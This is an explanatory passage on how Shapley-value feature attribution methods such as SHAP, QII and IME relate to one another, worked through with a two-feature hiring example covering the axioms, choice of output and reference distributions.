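# How Shapley-value feature attribution methods relate to one another

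## What a Shapley-value attribution is

A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one per input feature, that divides a machine-learning model's output for one input among the features. Many common methods compute these numbers with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

Suppose a moving company uses a model to score job applicants from 0 ("no hire") to 1 ("hire"), and one applicant scores 1. How much of that score is due to each feature? *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses a minimal version of this case, adapted from an earlier paper on quantitative input influence (QII), one of the Shapley-based methods. Each applicant has two binary features, being male and being a good lifter. An input lists their values in that order, so (1,0) is a man who is not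 a good lifter. A model is a function $f$ that turns a complete input into a score. The example has two models. $f_{male}$ scores every man 1 and every woman 0, while $f_{both}$ scores an applicant 1 only if he is male and a good lifter.

| Male | Good lifter | Probability | $f_{male}$ | $f_{both}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

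The explained input, the one whose prediction needs an explanation, is $x = (1,1)$. Both models score it 1.

For $f_{male}$ the answer seems obvious, since lifting plays no part in the score. The answer is less clear for $f_{both}$. If an applicant has both features, changing either one from 1 to 0 lowers the score to 0, which suggests that each feature is responsible for the whole score, and the two credits then add up to 2. If an applicant has neither feature, adding one of them leaves the score at 0, so the credits add up to 0. The difficulty comes from an interaction, which is a part of the model's output that depends on several features jointly and is not a sum of separate effects. Any rule for dividing the score has to specify how the interaction is credited to the features.

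### From a model to a game

Shapley's rule applies to a cooperative game, which consists of a set of players and a function $v$ that gives every group of players a payoff. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees work that day. Given the profit for every possible set of employees, the rule determines how much of the total profit to credit to each employee.

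In a feature attribution the features are the players. A coalition $S$ is a set of features treated as present, at the values they have in the explained input, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those features are present. With $N$ for the set of all features, $v(N)$ is simply the prediction $f(x)$. The payoff with every feature absent, $v(\emptyset)$, is the base value. The attributions divide the difference between the two, $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$. (Many papers subtract the base value from every payoff at the outset, so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The attributions come out the same.)

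The base value therefore determines the total to be divided among the features. If the base value is the score of an applicant with neither feature, the total for $f_{both}$ is 1. If it is the average score over all applicants, which is 0.5 for $f_{both}$ and 0.9 for $f_{male}$, the totals are only 0.5 and 0.1, respectively.

The model supplies only one of the payoffs the game needs. For example, $f_{both}$ has an output for a man who lifts well but none for a man whose lifting ability is unknown. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP method, note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, and Chen and colleagues title a section "Machine learning models are not coalitional games". The model determines the payoff of one coalition out of four when there are two features, and one out of 1,024 when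 there are ten. The analyst has to define the others. Some early methods trained a separate model for every subset of features. More often, the analyst keeps the one model and replaces the missing inputs with substitute values, taken from a single chosen input or averaged over a reference distribution.

A single chosen input makes for the simplest arithmetic. Call it the reference input $r$. To find $v(S)$, build a composite input that agrees with $x$ on the features in $S$ and with $r$ on all the others, and run the model on it. Merrick and Taly call the result a single-reference game. For $f_{both}$ with $r = (0,0)$ it looks like this:

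| Features present | Composite input | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0 |
| male | (1,0) | 0 |
| good lifter | (0,1) | 0 |
| male, good lifter | (1,1) | 1 |

One of these composites, (0,1), has probability zero among the company's applicants. It is an off-distribution input, meaning a combination of values that the data would rarely or never produce, but the attribution still depends on the model's output for it.

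### The formula

Suppose the features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in payoff when it joins. If "male" joins first, the payoff stays at 0 and then rises to 1 when "good lifter" joins, so "male" gets 0 and "good lifter" gets 1. The credits swap in the opposite order. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, here 0.5 for each feature, and the two values add up to the full difference of 1. Each 0.5 is the mean of a change of 0 and a change of 1; no single comparison in the table shows a change of 0.5. For $f_{male}$ against the same reference, "male" gets 1 in both orders and "good lifter" gets 0.

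For $d$ features there are $d!$ orders. Writing $P_i^{\pi}$ for the set of features that come before feature $i$ in the order $\pi$, the ordering form of the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right].$$

Many orders put the same set of features ahead of $i$, and their terms in the sum are identical. A given coalition $S$ comes before $i$ in exactly $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ orders: arrange the members of $S$, place $i$, arrange the rest. Collecting the equal terms gives the subset form, which is the one most papers print:

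$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

Each coalition size, from 0 up to $d-1$, has a total weight of $1/d$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With three features, the change from adding $i$ has weight 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions containing one other feature, and 1/3 for the coalition containing both.

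Exact calculation with the subset form requires the payoffs of all $2^d$ coalitions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this generally infeasible beyond 20 features, where the number of coalitions exceeds one million.

### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is one of many possible rules, and the usual argument for it is axiomatic. Shapley proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions for every game. The version of the list now usual in machine learning has four conditions.

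| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The attributions add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the base value. | $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ |
| Symmetry | Two features that always change the payoff by the same amount get equal attributions. | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ |
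| Dummy | A feature that never changes the payoff gets zero. | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$ |
| Linearity | If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. | $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta w) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(w)$ |

The proof, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, starts with simple games in which the payoff is 1 when every feature in a set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives every feature outside $T$ zero. Symmetry makes the shares inside $T$ equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so each feature in $T$ gets one divided by the size of $T$. The game for $f_{both}$ against (0,0) is one of these games, with both features in $T$, so the axioms alone force the answer of 0.5 each. Any game, once its base value is subtracted, is a unique weighted sum of these simple games, so by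 linearity the axioms determine the shares in every game.

With two features the outcome is easy to read. Feature 1 receives

$$\phi_1(v) = \left[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)\right],$$

its separate effect plus half of the interaction. The equal split is a consequence of the symmetry axiom. It is not something anyone has found out about male applicants or about lifting.

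Other lists of axioms exist. Shapley's own list, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics under *Shapley value*, has three because his efficiency condition also covers players who contribute nothing. Lundberg and Lee use a different three: the attributions and the base value add up to the prediction; a missing feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. They claimed that these conditions made symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. In it, a model multiplies three features together, each equal to 1 in the explained input, and the features are always added in the same order. The last feature gets all the credit and the other two get none. This rule satisfies all three of Lundberg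 and Lee's conditions, and only symmetry excludes it. The four axioms in the table are therefore a safer choice when citing the uniqueness theorem.

### What the uniqueness theorem covers

Every line of that table is about $v$, and the model $f$ does not appear in it. Changing the reference input is enough to show that the difference between $v$ and $f$ matters.

The attributions change if the same applicant, under the same model $f_{both}$, is compared with a man who is not a good lifter, so that $r = (1,0)$. The payoff is 0 with no features present and 0 with only "male" present, because the reference is already male. It is 1 with only "good lifter" present and 1 with both. "Male" now gets 0 and "good lifter" gets 1, even though $f_{both}$ treats its two features identically and the applicant has the value 1 on both. All four axioms hold, and "male" is a dummy in this game because the applicant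 and the reference don't differ on it. The dummy axiom is about the game rather than the model, so this attribution of 0 doesn't imply that the model ignores sex, and in fact $f_{both}$ scores every woman 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi also construct a case in which a feature absent from the model's formula gets half of the total attribution. This happens because their game averages the model's output over data that match the values of the present features, and the ignored feature is correlated with the one the model uses. They write that there are "two functions at work", the model and the game, and that the axioms have no natural interpretation for such a game. They conclude that the variety of games makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

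Once the game is fixed, the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies the four axioms. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the value of a given game even if they are applied only to the games that can be built by adding and subtracting its subgames. But the theorem can't determine which game to use. Lundberg and Lee include this condition in their statement of the theorem, which gives a single solution "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, for a given decision about what an absent feature means. Merrick and Taly mention that some researchers think Shapley values may be the only attribution method that complies with a legal right to an explanation. Such an argument would also have to defend the choice of game, and the axioms don't help with that.

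### Game, value and estimator

The name of a method often refers at once to three things that are better kept separate: the game, the Shapley values of that game, and the estimator, which is a procedure for approximating those values.

SHAP is the best-known case. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values of a game whose payoff is the model's expected output given the values of the present features. They describe several ways to compute these values, including KernelSHAP, which gets all the attributions at once from a weighted linear regression. Because the expectations are hard to calculate, they also propose treating the features as independent, which gives a different game when the features are dependent. A chart labelled "SHAP" may therefore show the values of the game in the definition or an estimate of the values of a different game.

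The distinction matters most when two attributions disagree. More computing time reduces the sampling error of an estimator that samples a few hundred orders, but it cannot remove a difference between two games. Merrick and Taly calculated the exact attributions for $f_{both}$ at (1,1) under the games of four published methods. The share of "male" ranged from 0.028 under SHAP's definition to 0.375 under IME, an older method by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. In that classification, IME, QII, SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a version for models built from decision trees) all explain the prediction and summarise influence with the Shapley value, so they differ only in how they remove features.

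The value in the middle is a choice as well. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, gives every coalition equal weight. For a product of three features, each 1 in the explained input and 0 in the reference, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. The Banzhaf value gives each 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the score unassigned and so breaks efficiency. The methods compared here all keep the Shapley value, and the decisions that remain for someone who uses one of them are these, in the order in which they arise:

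1. The output to explain. It can be a score, a probability, a yes-or-no decision or some other quantity computed from the model.
2. What replaces an absent feature: the value in one reference input, or random draws from a reference distribution.
3. Whether the replacement values depend on the values of the features that are present.
4. Which reference inputs to use in practice, how many of them, and whether to report only the average of the results.
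5. The algorithm. It ought to leave the game alone and only compute or approximate its Shapley values, but some algorithms bring in a game of their own.

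## Choosing the output to explain: quantitative input influence

The moving company can explain several outputs of its scoring model. A rejected applicant asks about the decision on her own application, a regulator asks why the model approves fewer women than men, and a data scientist may care about the score before the company turns it into a decision. Each of these quantities defines a different game, even if the model and the treatment of absent features stay the same.

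Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, introduced QII, a family of measures for answering questions of all these kinds. To calculate any of them, an analyst must be able to run the system on inputs she chooses and must know the data it operates on, but she doesn't need to see inside it.

### The quantity of interest

The analyst first chooses a quantity of interest, $Q$, which is a number that describes the system's behaviour when its inputs come from a given distribution. Datta and colleagues mostly consider a classifier $c$ that outputs 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. Their main quantities are these:

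| Quantity of interest | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual outcome | $\Pr(c = 1 \mid X = x)$ | The chance that applicant $x$ gets a positive decision |
| Actual outcome | $\Pr(c = c(x) \mid X = x)$ | The chance that $x$ keeps the decision she received |
| Group outcome | $\Pr(c = 1 \mid X \in Y)$ | The approval rate in group $Y$ |
| Group disparity | $\lvert \Pr(c = 1 \mid X \in Y) - \Pr(c = 1 \mid X \notin Y) \rvert$ | The gap in approval rates between $Y$ and everyone else |

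For a deterministic classifier, the individual quantities are 0 or 1 and become informative only when the analyst randomises some of the applicant's features. A common rule in US employment measures disparity as the ratio of the two approval rates, which should be at least 80%. Datta and colleagues use the difference instead because the ratio is unstable when few people get a positive decision.

### Randomising one feature

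Unary QII, the simplest member of the family, is the change in $Q$ when a random draw replaces the value of one input $i$:

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

Here $X$ is a random input, $U$ is a second, independent draw from the same population, and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the input that takes feature $i$ from $U$ and the other features from $X$. The independent draw breaks the correlation between feature $i$ and the other features, so any change in $Q$ must come from how the classifier uses feature $i$.

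Datta and colleagues illustrate this with the moving company. Suppose the classifier approves 20% of women. Replacing each woman's gender with a random value leaves the number of approvals unchanged, so gender has no influence on the women's approval rate, although it is correlated with the outcome. Replacing each woman's lifting ability with a random value raises approvals by 20%, so the women's actual lifting abilities lower their approval rate. The influence of lifting ability is negative because the definition subtracts the randomised rate from the actual one.

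The sign also depends on which individual quantity the analyst picks. Suppose randomising a feature gives a rejected applicant a 0.3 chance of approval. The feature's influence on the individual outcome is $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$. Its influence on the actual outcome is $1 - 0.7 = +0.3$, the probability that randomising the feature changes the decision. For an approved applicant, the two quantities agree. The signs for rejected applicants are therefore ambiguous in a chart that isn't labelled with the quantity it shows.

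To compare unary QII with ordinary measures of association, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers on two data sets. With Adult, a set of US census records, the classifiers predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which followed people born between 1980 and 1984, they predicted whether a person had a history of arrests. Each task had one version of the classifier with gender as an input and one without it. For logistic regression on Adult, the correlation between gender and the classifier's output was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it, while the average unary QII of gender fell from 0.036 to 0. The QII is 0 by definition when gender isn't an input, because changing a value that the classifier never receives can't change its output. The near-constant correlation is the experimental finding, and it shows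 how little an association reveals about whether a classifier uses a feature.

They also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They assigned random ZIP codes to the people in the data and made a fraction of the codes discriminatory, so that everyone in the protected group who lived in one of them received a negative decision. As that fraction grew, the influence of gender in the Adult data increased almost linearly. The influence of marital status, originally the strongest feature, fell because it now decided fewer cases.

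### From one feature to sets of features

Unary QII fails when features interact. For a woman who lifts badly, both unary influences under $f_{both}$ are zero, since she stays rejected unless both features change. Zero influences are common in practice. Datta and colleagues evaluated 19,537 individuals from the Adult data, and more than half had zero unary influence for every input.

Their remedy is to randomise several features at once. Set QII is

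$$\iota(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S),$$

where $X_{-S}U_S$ takes all the features in $S$ from $U$. Marginal QII is the additional influence of feature $i$ once the analyst has already randomised the features in $S$:

$$\iota(i, S) = \iota(S \cup \{i\}) - \iota(S) = Q(X_{-S}U_S) - Q(X_{-S \cup \{i\}}U_{S \cup \{i\}}).$$

A feature has a separate marginal QII for every set it could join, and these can differ widely. Averaging them with the Shapley weights gives one number per feature. In game-theoretic terms, the coalition $S$ is the set of features the analyst has randomised, and its payoff is $\iota(S)$.

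Datta and colleagues object to the additivity axiom. They write that it "makes little intuitive sense" here, because it implies that multiplying $Q$ by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant. They prefer a theorem by H. Peyton Young, which replaces the additivity and dummy axioms with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another, its value must be at least as large too. But both sets of axioms lead to the Shapley value, so Shapley-based QII is additive even when additivity isn't assumed. The averaging of attributions over groups depends on this additivity.

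Datta and colleagues call their general recipe a transparency schema. It has four parts: a quantity of interest $Q$, an intervention distribution that supplies the replacement values, a difference measure that compares $Q$ before and after randomising, and an aggregation technique such as the Shapley value. The difference measure is normally subtraction, but if the system outputs a whole probability distribution, the analyst needs a distance between distributions. The intervention distribution can also be a single constant input. To explain why a system classified person A differently from person B, Datta and colleagues suggest using A's classification as the quantity of interest and B's features as the replacement values, which amounts to a single-reference game with B as the reference input.

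The reports on individuals apply the Shapley value to each person's own outcome. "Mr. X" is a 23-year-old from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,344, whom the Adult classifier labelled as low-income. Only 2.1% of people with capital gains above $10,000 have low incomes, so he might suspect that the label was due to his ethnicity or country of origin. Marital status, relationship (his position in the household) and education received the largest attributions towards the negative label. "Mr. Z" is a Black man born in 1984 with no history of drug use or smoking, but the other classifier predicted that he had been arrested. The most influential features were race, birth year and gender. These cases illustrate the reports but don't test whether the sizes of the attributions are right, because, unlike in the ZIP-code experiment, nobody knew the correct answer in advance.

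### Why randomising and fixing give the same attributions

For an individual's outcome, KernelSHAP's game and QII's game have the same Shapley values, provided that the output and the reference distribution are the same. The games differ in how they define a coalition, which contains the features that keep the applicant's values in KernelSHAP and the features that lose those values in QII.

Let $v$ be the marginal game, in which the analyst averages the model's output over reference inputs that she draws without regard to the present features' values:

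$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_U\left[f(x_S, U_{N \setminus S})\right].$$

Randomising the features in $S$ leaves those in $N \setminus S$ at the applicant's values. The expected output is then $v(N \setminus S)$, so set QII is

$$\iota(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S).$$

Game theorists call the right-hand side the dual of $v$. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* as the value lost when a coalition leaves.

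To see that a game and its dual have the same Shapley values, take any order of the features and let $P$ be the set of features ahead of $i$. In the dual game, $i$ gets the credit

$$\iota(P \cup \{i\}) - \iota(P) = v(N \setminus P) - v(N \setminus (P \cup \{i\})).$$

In the reversed order, the features ahead of $i$ are exactly those that used to come after it, the set $N \setminus (P \cup \{i\})$. When $i$ joins them in the original game, the payoff changes by the amount on the right-hand side. So the credit for $i$ in the dual game under one order equals its credit in the original game under the reversed order. Every order is the reverse of exactly one order, so averaging over all orders gives $i$ the same credit in both games. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) gives an equivalent proof for the subset form by pairing each coalition $C$ with $N \setminus (C \cup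 \{i\})$.

The example of $f_{both}$ at $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the only reference input, shows how this works:

| Set $S$ | Output gained by fixing $S$ | Output lost by replacing $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| male | 0 | 1 |
| good lifter | 0 | 1 |
| male, good lifter | 1 | 1 |

In the order "male, good lifter", fixing the features gives all the credit to "good lifter", while replacing them gives it all to "male", because the first replacement brings the score down to 0. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 0.5 with either method. Voting power can likewise be measured by a player's contribution to passing a proposal or to blocking one. In *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, Abe (2026) includes the requirement that both measures give a player equal power among the axioms for the Shapley–Shubik index, the Shapley value applied to voting.

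The equality holds for the averages, not for the separate payoffs. Unary QII is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, which is only one of the changes in the Shapley average, with weight $1/d$. In the table, the two unary influences add up to 2 rather than 1. A chart of unary QII can therefore look very different from a KernelSHAP chart for the same applicant, while a chart of Shapley-averaged QII can differ only because of the output, the reference distribution or estimation error. Merrick and Taly report different numbers for the two methods on $f_{both}$ because they take QII to draw each absent feature separately, whereas set QII is defined with joint draws. In software, the name may mean only the averaged version. TruEra's *Understanding Quantitative Input Influence (QII)* describes QII values as "unbiased estimates of Shapley values".

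### Groups and gaps between groups

A group's approval rate is the average of its members' outcomes, and this remains true after the analyst randomises any set of features. The group's game is therefore the average of the members' games. By linearity its Shapley values are the averages of theirs:

$$\phi_i(\iota_Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{x \in Y} \phi_i(\iota_x).$$

An analyst who already has individual attributions can explain the group's rate by averaging them. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a game about how much each feature improves a classifier's fit. In that game, a feature's value on a pooled data set is the sum of its values on the parts.

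In the moving company, five out of nine men are good lifters. With $(0,0)$ as the reference input, each of these men gets attributions for $f_{both}$ of 0.5 for "male" and 0.5 for "good lifter", and everyone else gets zeros. Men average 0.278 for each feature, which adds up to their approval rate of 0.556. Women have an approval rate of 0. Subtracting the women's averages from the men's divides the gap of 0.556 equally between the two features.

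This subtraction works for a signed gap, men's rate minus women's. Datta and colleagues' disparity measure takes the absolute value of the gap. This is harmless as long as the gap keeps its direction whichever features the analyst randomises. If the gap changes direction, linearity no longer applies. Suppose another of the company's models adds up points from a lifting test and a driving test. On average, men score 0.3 points higher on lifting and women score 0.2 points higher on driving. Randomising the points from one test removes that test's part of the gap.

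| Tests randomised | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| lifting | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| driving | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values of the signed gap are 0.3 for lifting and −0.2 for driving. For the absolute gap they are 0.1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 0.1, but with the absolute gap the driving test appears irrelevant, even though it offsets two thirds of the men's advantage from the lifting test. An analyst can avoid this by explaining the signed gap and stating which group it favours.

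Datta and colleagues applied the unary version to their two data sets. In Adult, randomising marital status reduced the gap between the sexes by 0.09 and randomising sex reduced it by 0.07, while randomising relationship increased it by 0.09. In the arrest data, randomising drug history increased the gap between racial groups by 0.08, and they concluded that using drug history makes that classifier's decisions fairer. Their definition subtracts the randomised gap from the original one, but their charts and discussion give the change after randomising, so the signs are reversed.

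They also write that a classifier "would be fairer" if it did not use the inputs that widen the gap. This is true when a fixed classifier receives random values for one of those inputs, but not necessarily when a classifier is retrained without the input, because it can then rely more heavily on correlated features. In their own experiment, the correlation between gender and the output hardly changed when they retrained without gender.

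Small groups cause a further problem if the analyst wants to publish the results without revealing anything about individuals. Datta and colleagues protect privacy by adding random noise, which must be larger when one person's record can affect the result more. For the disparity between women and men in Adult, the noise was negligible. For a racial category with 271 members, the noise had a 0.13 probability of exceeding 0.005, the level at which they consider the measure useless.

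All of this requires being able to query the system. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, point out that an auditor may not have this access, and that when a human takes part in the decision, it may not be a fixed function of the features.

### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

The choice of output matters even for one person and one simple model. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features, the log-odds $\eta = \log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. An S-shaped function converts $\eta$ into $p$, and a threshold turns $p$ into a yes-or-no decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that explanations of these three outputs can disagree about which feature matters most, and even about whether a feature counted for or against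 the applicant. This can happen even though a higher value of one output never goes with a lower value of another.

They derive formulas for two independent, normally distributed features. Independence makes several common games coincide, so any differences between attributions must come from the choice of output. For the log-odds, the attribution of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) reports a similar result for binary naive Bayes classifiers, whose log-odds contributions differ from the Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for everyone. For probabilities and decisions, the attributions also depend on each feature's variance and on the applicant's other values.

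Suppose the moving company uses a logistic model with $\eta = 1 + x_1 + x_2$ and hires anyone with $\eta \geq 0$. The lifting score $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 2, the driving score $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 1, and both have a mean of 0. An applicant scores −0.2 for lifting and 0.3 for driving.

| | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff, no features present | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
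| Payoff, lifting only | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Payoff, driving only | 1.3 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Payoff, both | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Attribution to lifting** | −0.20 | +0.04 | +0.19 |
| **Attribution to driving** | +0.30 | +0.07 | +0.14 |

The 0.79, for example, is the chance that $0.8 + x_2$ is at least 0 when the driving score is still unknown. Lifting counted against the applicant on the log-odds scale but in her favour on the probability scale, though less than driving did. When the output explained was the decision, lifting was the most important reason for hiring her.

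None of these attributions is a mistake. Her lifting score is slightly below average, which lowers the expected log-odds. But lifting scores vary widely, and an applicant with an unknown score could have a very bad one. Learning that hers is close to average rules this out, and for an applicant who is likely to pass anyway, less uncertainty means a higher expected probability of being hired. Kumar and Chandran separate the change in the expected log-odds from the reduction in uncertainty, and only the change in the expected log-odds affects attributions on the log-odds scale. The sign can reverse only when we average over a spread of reference inputs. With a single reference input, a lower lifting score could never raise the probability in this model, whatever the driving score.

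Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases for each of several settings. With the same intercept and standard deviations as in this example, the signs of the attributions differed between log-odds and probability in 10.7% of cases, between probability and decision in 16.8%, and between log-odds and decision in 23.9%. The most important feature differed in 5.5%, 5.2% and 10.8%, respectively. With very small variances, the log-odds and probability attributions almost always agreed, because the S-curve is nearly straight over a short range. With very large variances, the probability attributions agreed with the decision attributions instead, because the curve resembles a step.

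The choice of output also affects rankings over a whole data set, which analysts often produce by summing the absolute values of each feature's attributions. In a simulation with a mean log-odds of 0 and standard deviations of 5 and 1, the first feature was 5 times as important as the second on the log-odds scale, 6.4 times for probabilities and 6.3 times for decisions. These percentages and ratios are specific to a model with two independent normal features, and models with many correlated features could disagree more or less often. But a single counterexample is enough to show that an explanation of the log-odds can't replace an explanation of the decision.

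Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output the user acts on, so a bank would explain the decision when accepting or rejecting a loan and the probability when estimating its expected losses. This is sensible, but attributions for decisions jump at the threshold. When the total score crosses it, the payoff with both features present changes from 0 to 1, so each feature's attribution changes by 0.5, and two nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations. Also, if the model approves everyone in the data, every payoff is 1 and every attribution is 0, however much the applicants' probabilities differ.

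## Choosing what replaces an absent feature

If the moving company decides to explain the score itself, the analyst must then choose values to replace the absent features. This choice changes the attributions even when the model has only two features and the attributions are calculated exactly.

There are four main options if the replacement values don't depend on the values of the present features. (The conditional game, in which they do, is a separate choice.)

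| Replacement | Source of the absent features' values | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed reference | The same input $r$ every time | Baseline Shapley |
| Input distribution | One random applicant, who supplies all the absent values | KernelSHAP |
| Product distribution | A different random applicant for each absent feature | QII, on one of two readings |
| Uniform distribution | All possible values of each feature, with equal probability | IME, on one of two readings |

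The product distribution keeps each value's frequency but removes the correlations between features. In the company's data, 10% of applicants are women and 50% are good lifters, but no woman is a good lifter. The input distribution therefore gives women who lift well a probability of 0, while the product distribution gives them a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The uniform distribution gives each of the four combinations of sex and lifting ability a probability of 0.25, regardless of the data.

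### One game with an adjustable reference distribution

Merrick and Taly write all of these options as a single game. Let $v_r$ be the single-reference game for the reference input $r$, so that

$$v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_{N \setminus S}).$$

Their unified game is the marginal game with reference inputs $R$ drawn from any distribution $D$:

$$v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[f(x_S, R_{N \setminus S})\right].$$

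Setting $D$ to the input distribution gives KernelSHAP's game, and setting it to the product or the uniform distribution gives the other games. A fixed reference is the special case in which $D$ assigns probability 1 to a single input.

Their Proposition 1 states that the Shapley values of the unified game are the averages of the single-reference Shapley values:

$$\phi_i(v_D) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[\phi_i(v_R)\right].$$

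The proof uses only linearity. Write $w_S$ for the Shapley weight of coalition $S$, which depends on the size of $S$ and the number of features. Then

$$\phi_i(v_D) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S \, \mathbb{E}_R\left[v_R(S \cup \{i\}) - v_R(S)\right] = \mathbb{E}_R\left[\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S \left(v_R(S \cup \{i\}) - v_R(S)\right)\right].$$

The first equality substitutes the definition of $v_D$ into the subset form of the Shapley value. The second moves the expectation outside a finite sum, which is allowed because the weights don't depend on $R$. The expression in the last square brackets is $\phi_i(v_R)$, which completes the proof. The proof requires the same distribution $D$ for every coalition, so it doesn't cover the conditional game, where the distribution depends on which features are present.

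The proposition reduces the comparison of these methods to a comparison of weights. For $f_{both}$ at $(1,1)$ there are only four possible reference inputs, and each has one pair of attributions:

| Reference input | Attribution to male | Attribution to good lifter | Weight, input | Weight, product | Weight, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
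| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Under the input distribution, "male" gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and "good lifter" gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. The same calculation with the other weights gives:

| Reference distribution | Base value | Male | Good lifter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
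| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The applicant, the model and the score of 1 are the same in every row, and there is no estimation error. "Male" gets a tenth of the total under the input distribution and half under the uniform distribution.

The input and product distributions can give different payoffs only when at least two features are absent. A single absent feature needs only one replacement value, which has the same probabilities under both distributions. With two features, therefore, only the base value can differ. It is 0.5 under the input distribution and 0.45 under the product distribution. The Shapley value divides this difference of 0.05 equally, so each feature gets 0.025 more under the product distribution.

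In larger models the payoffs can differ for any coalition that leaves at least two features absent, but only if the model contains an interaction between the absent features. A model without interactions is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, and the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v_D) = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\left[g_i(R_i)\right].$$

This depends on how often each value of feature $i$ occurs, not on the values that occur with it, so the input and product distributions give identical attributions.

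For a linear model, averaging over a distribution also gives the same attributions as using the average input as a single reference. This shortcut isn't safe for other models. The average applicant to the moving company is $(0.9, 0.5)$, and $f_{both}$ is not defined for fractions. The company could extend the model by multiplying the two values or by taking the smaller one. Both extensions give every possible applicant the same score as $f_{both}$, but with this reference, multiplying gives attributions of 0.075 and 0.475, while taking the smaller value gives 0.05 and 0.45.

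### Why a symmetric model gets unequal attributions

The model $f_{both}$ treats sex and lifting ability identically, and the applicant has the value 1 on both. Even so, "good lifter" gets nine times as much as "male" under the input distribution. The payoffs show why:

| Features present | Payoff under the input distribution |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| male | 0.5 |
| good lifter | 0.9 |
| male, good lifter | 1 |

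With "male" present, the payoff is the share of good lifters among the references, 0.5. With "good lifter" present, it is the share of men, 0.9. These payoffs differ, so the result doesn't violate the symmetry axiom.

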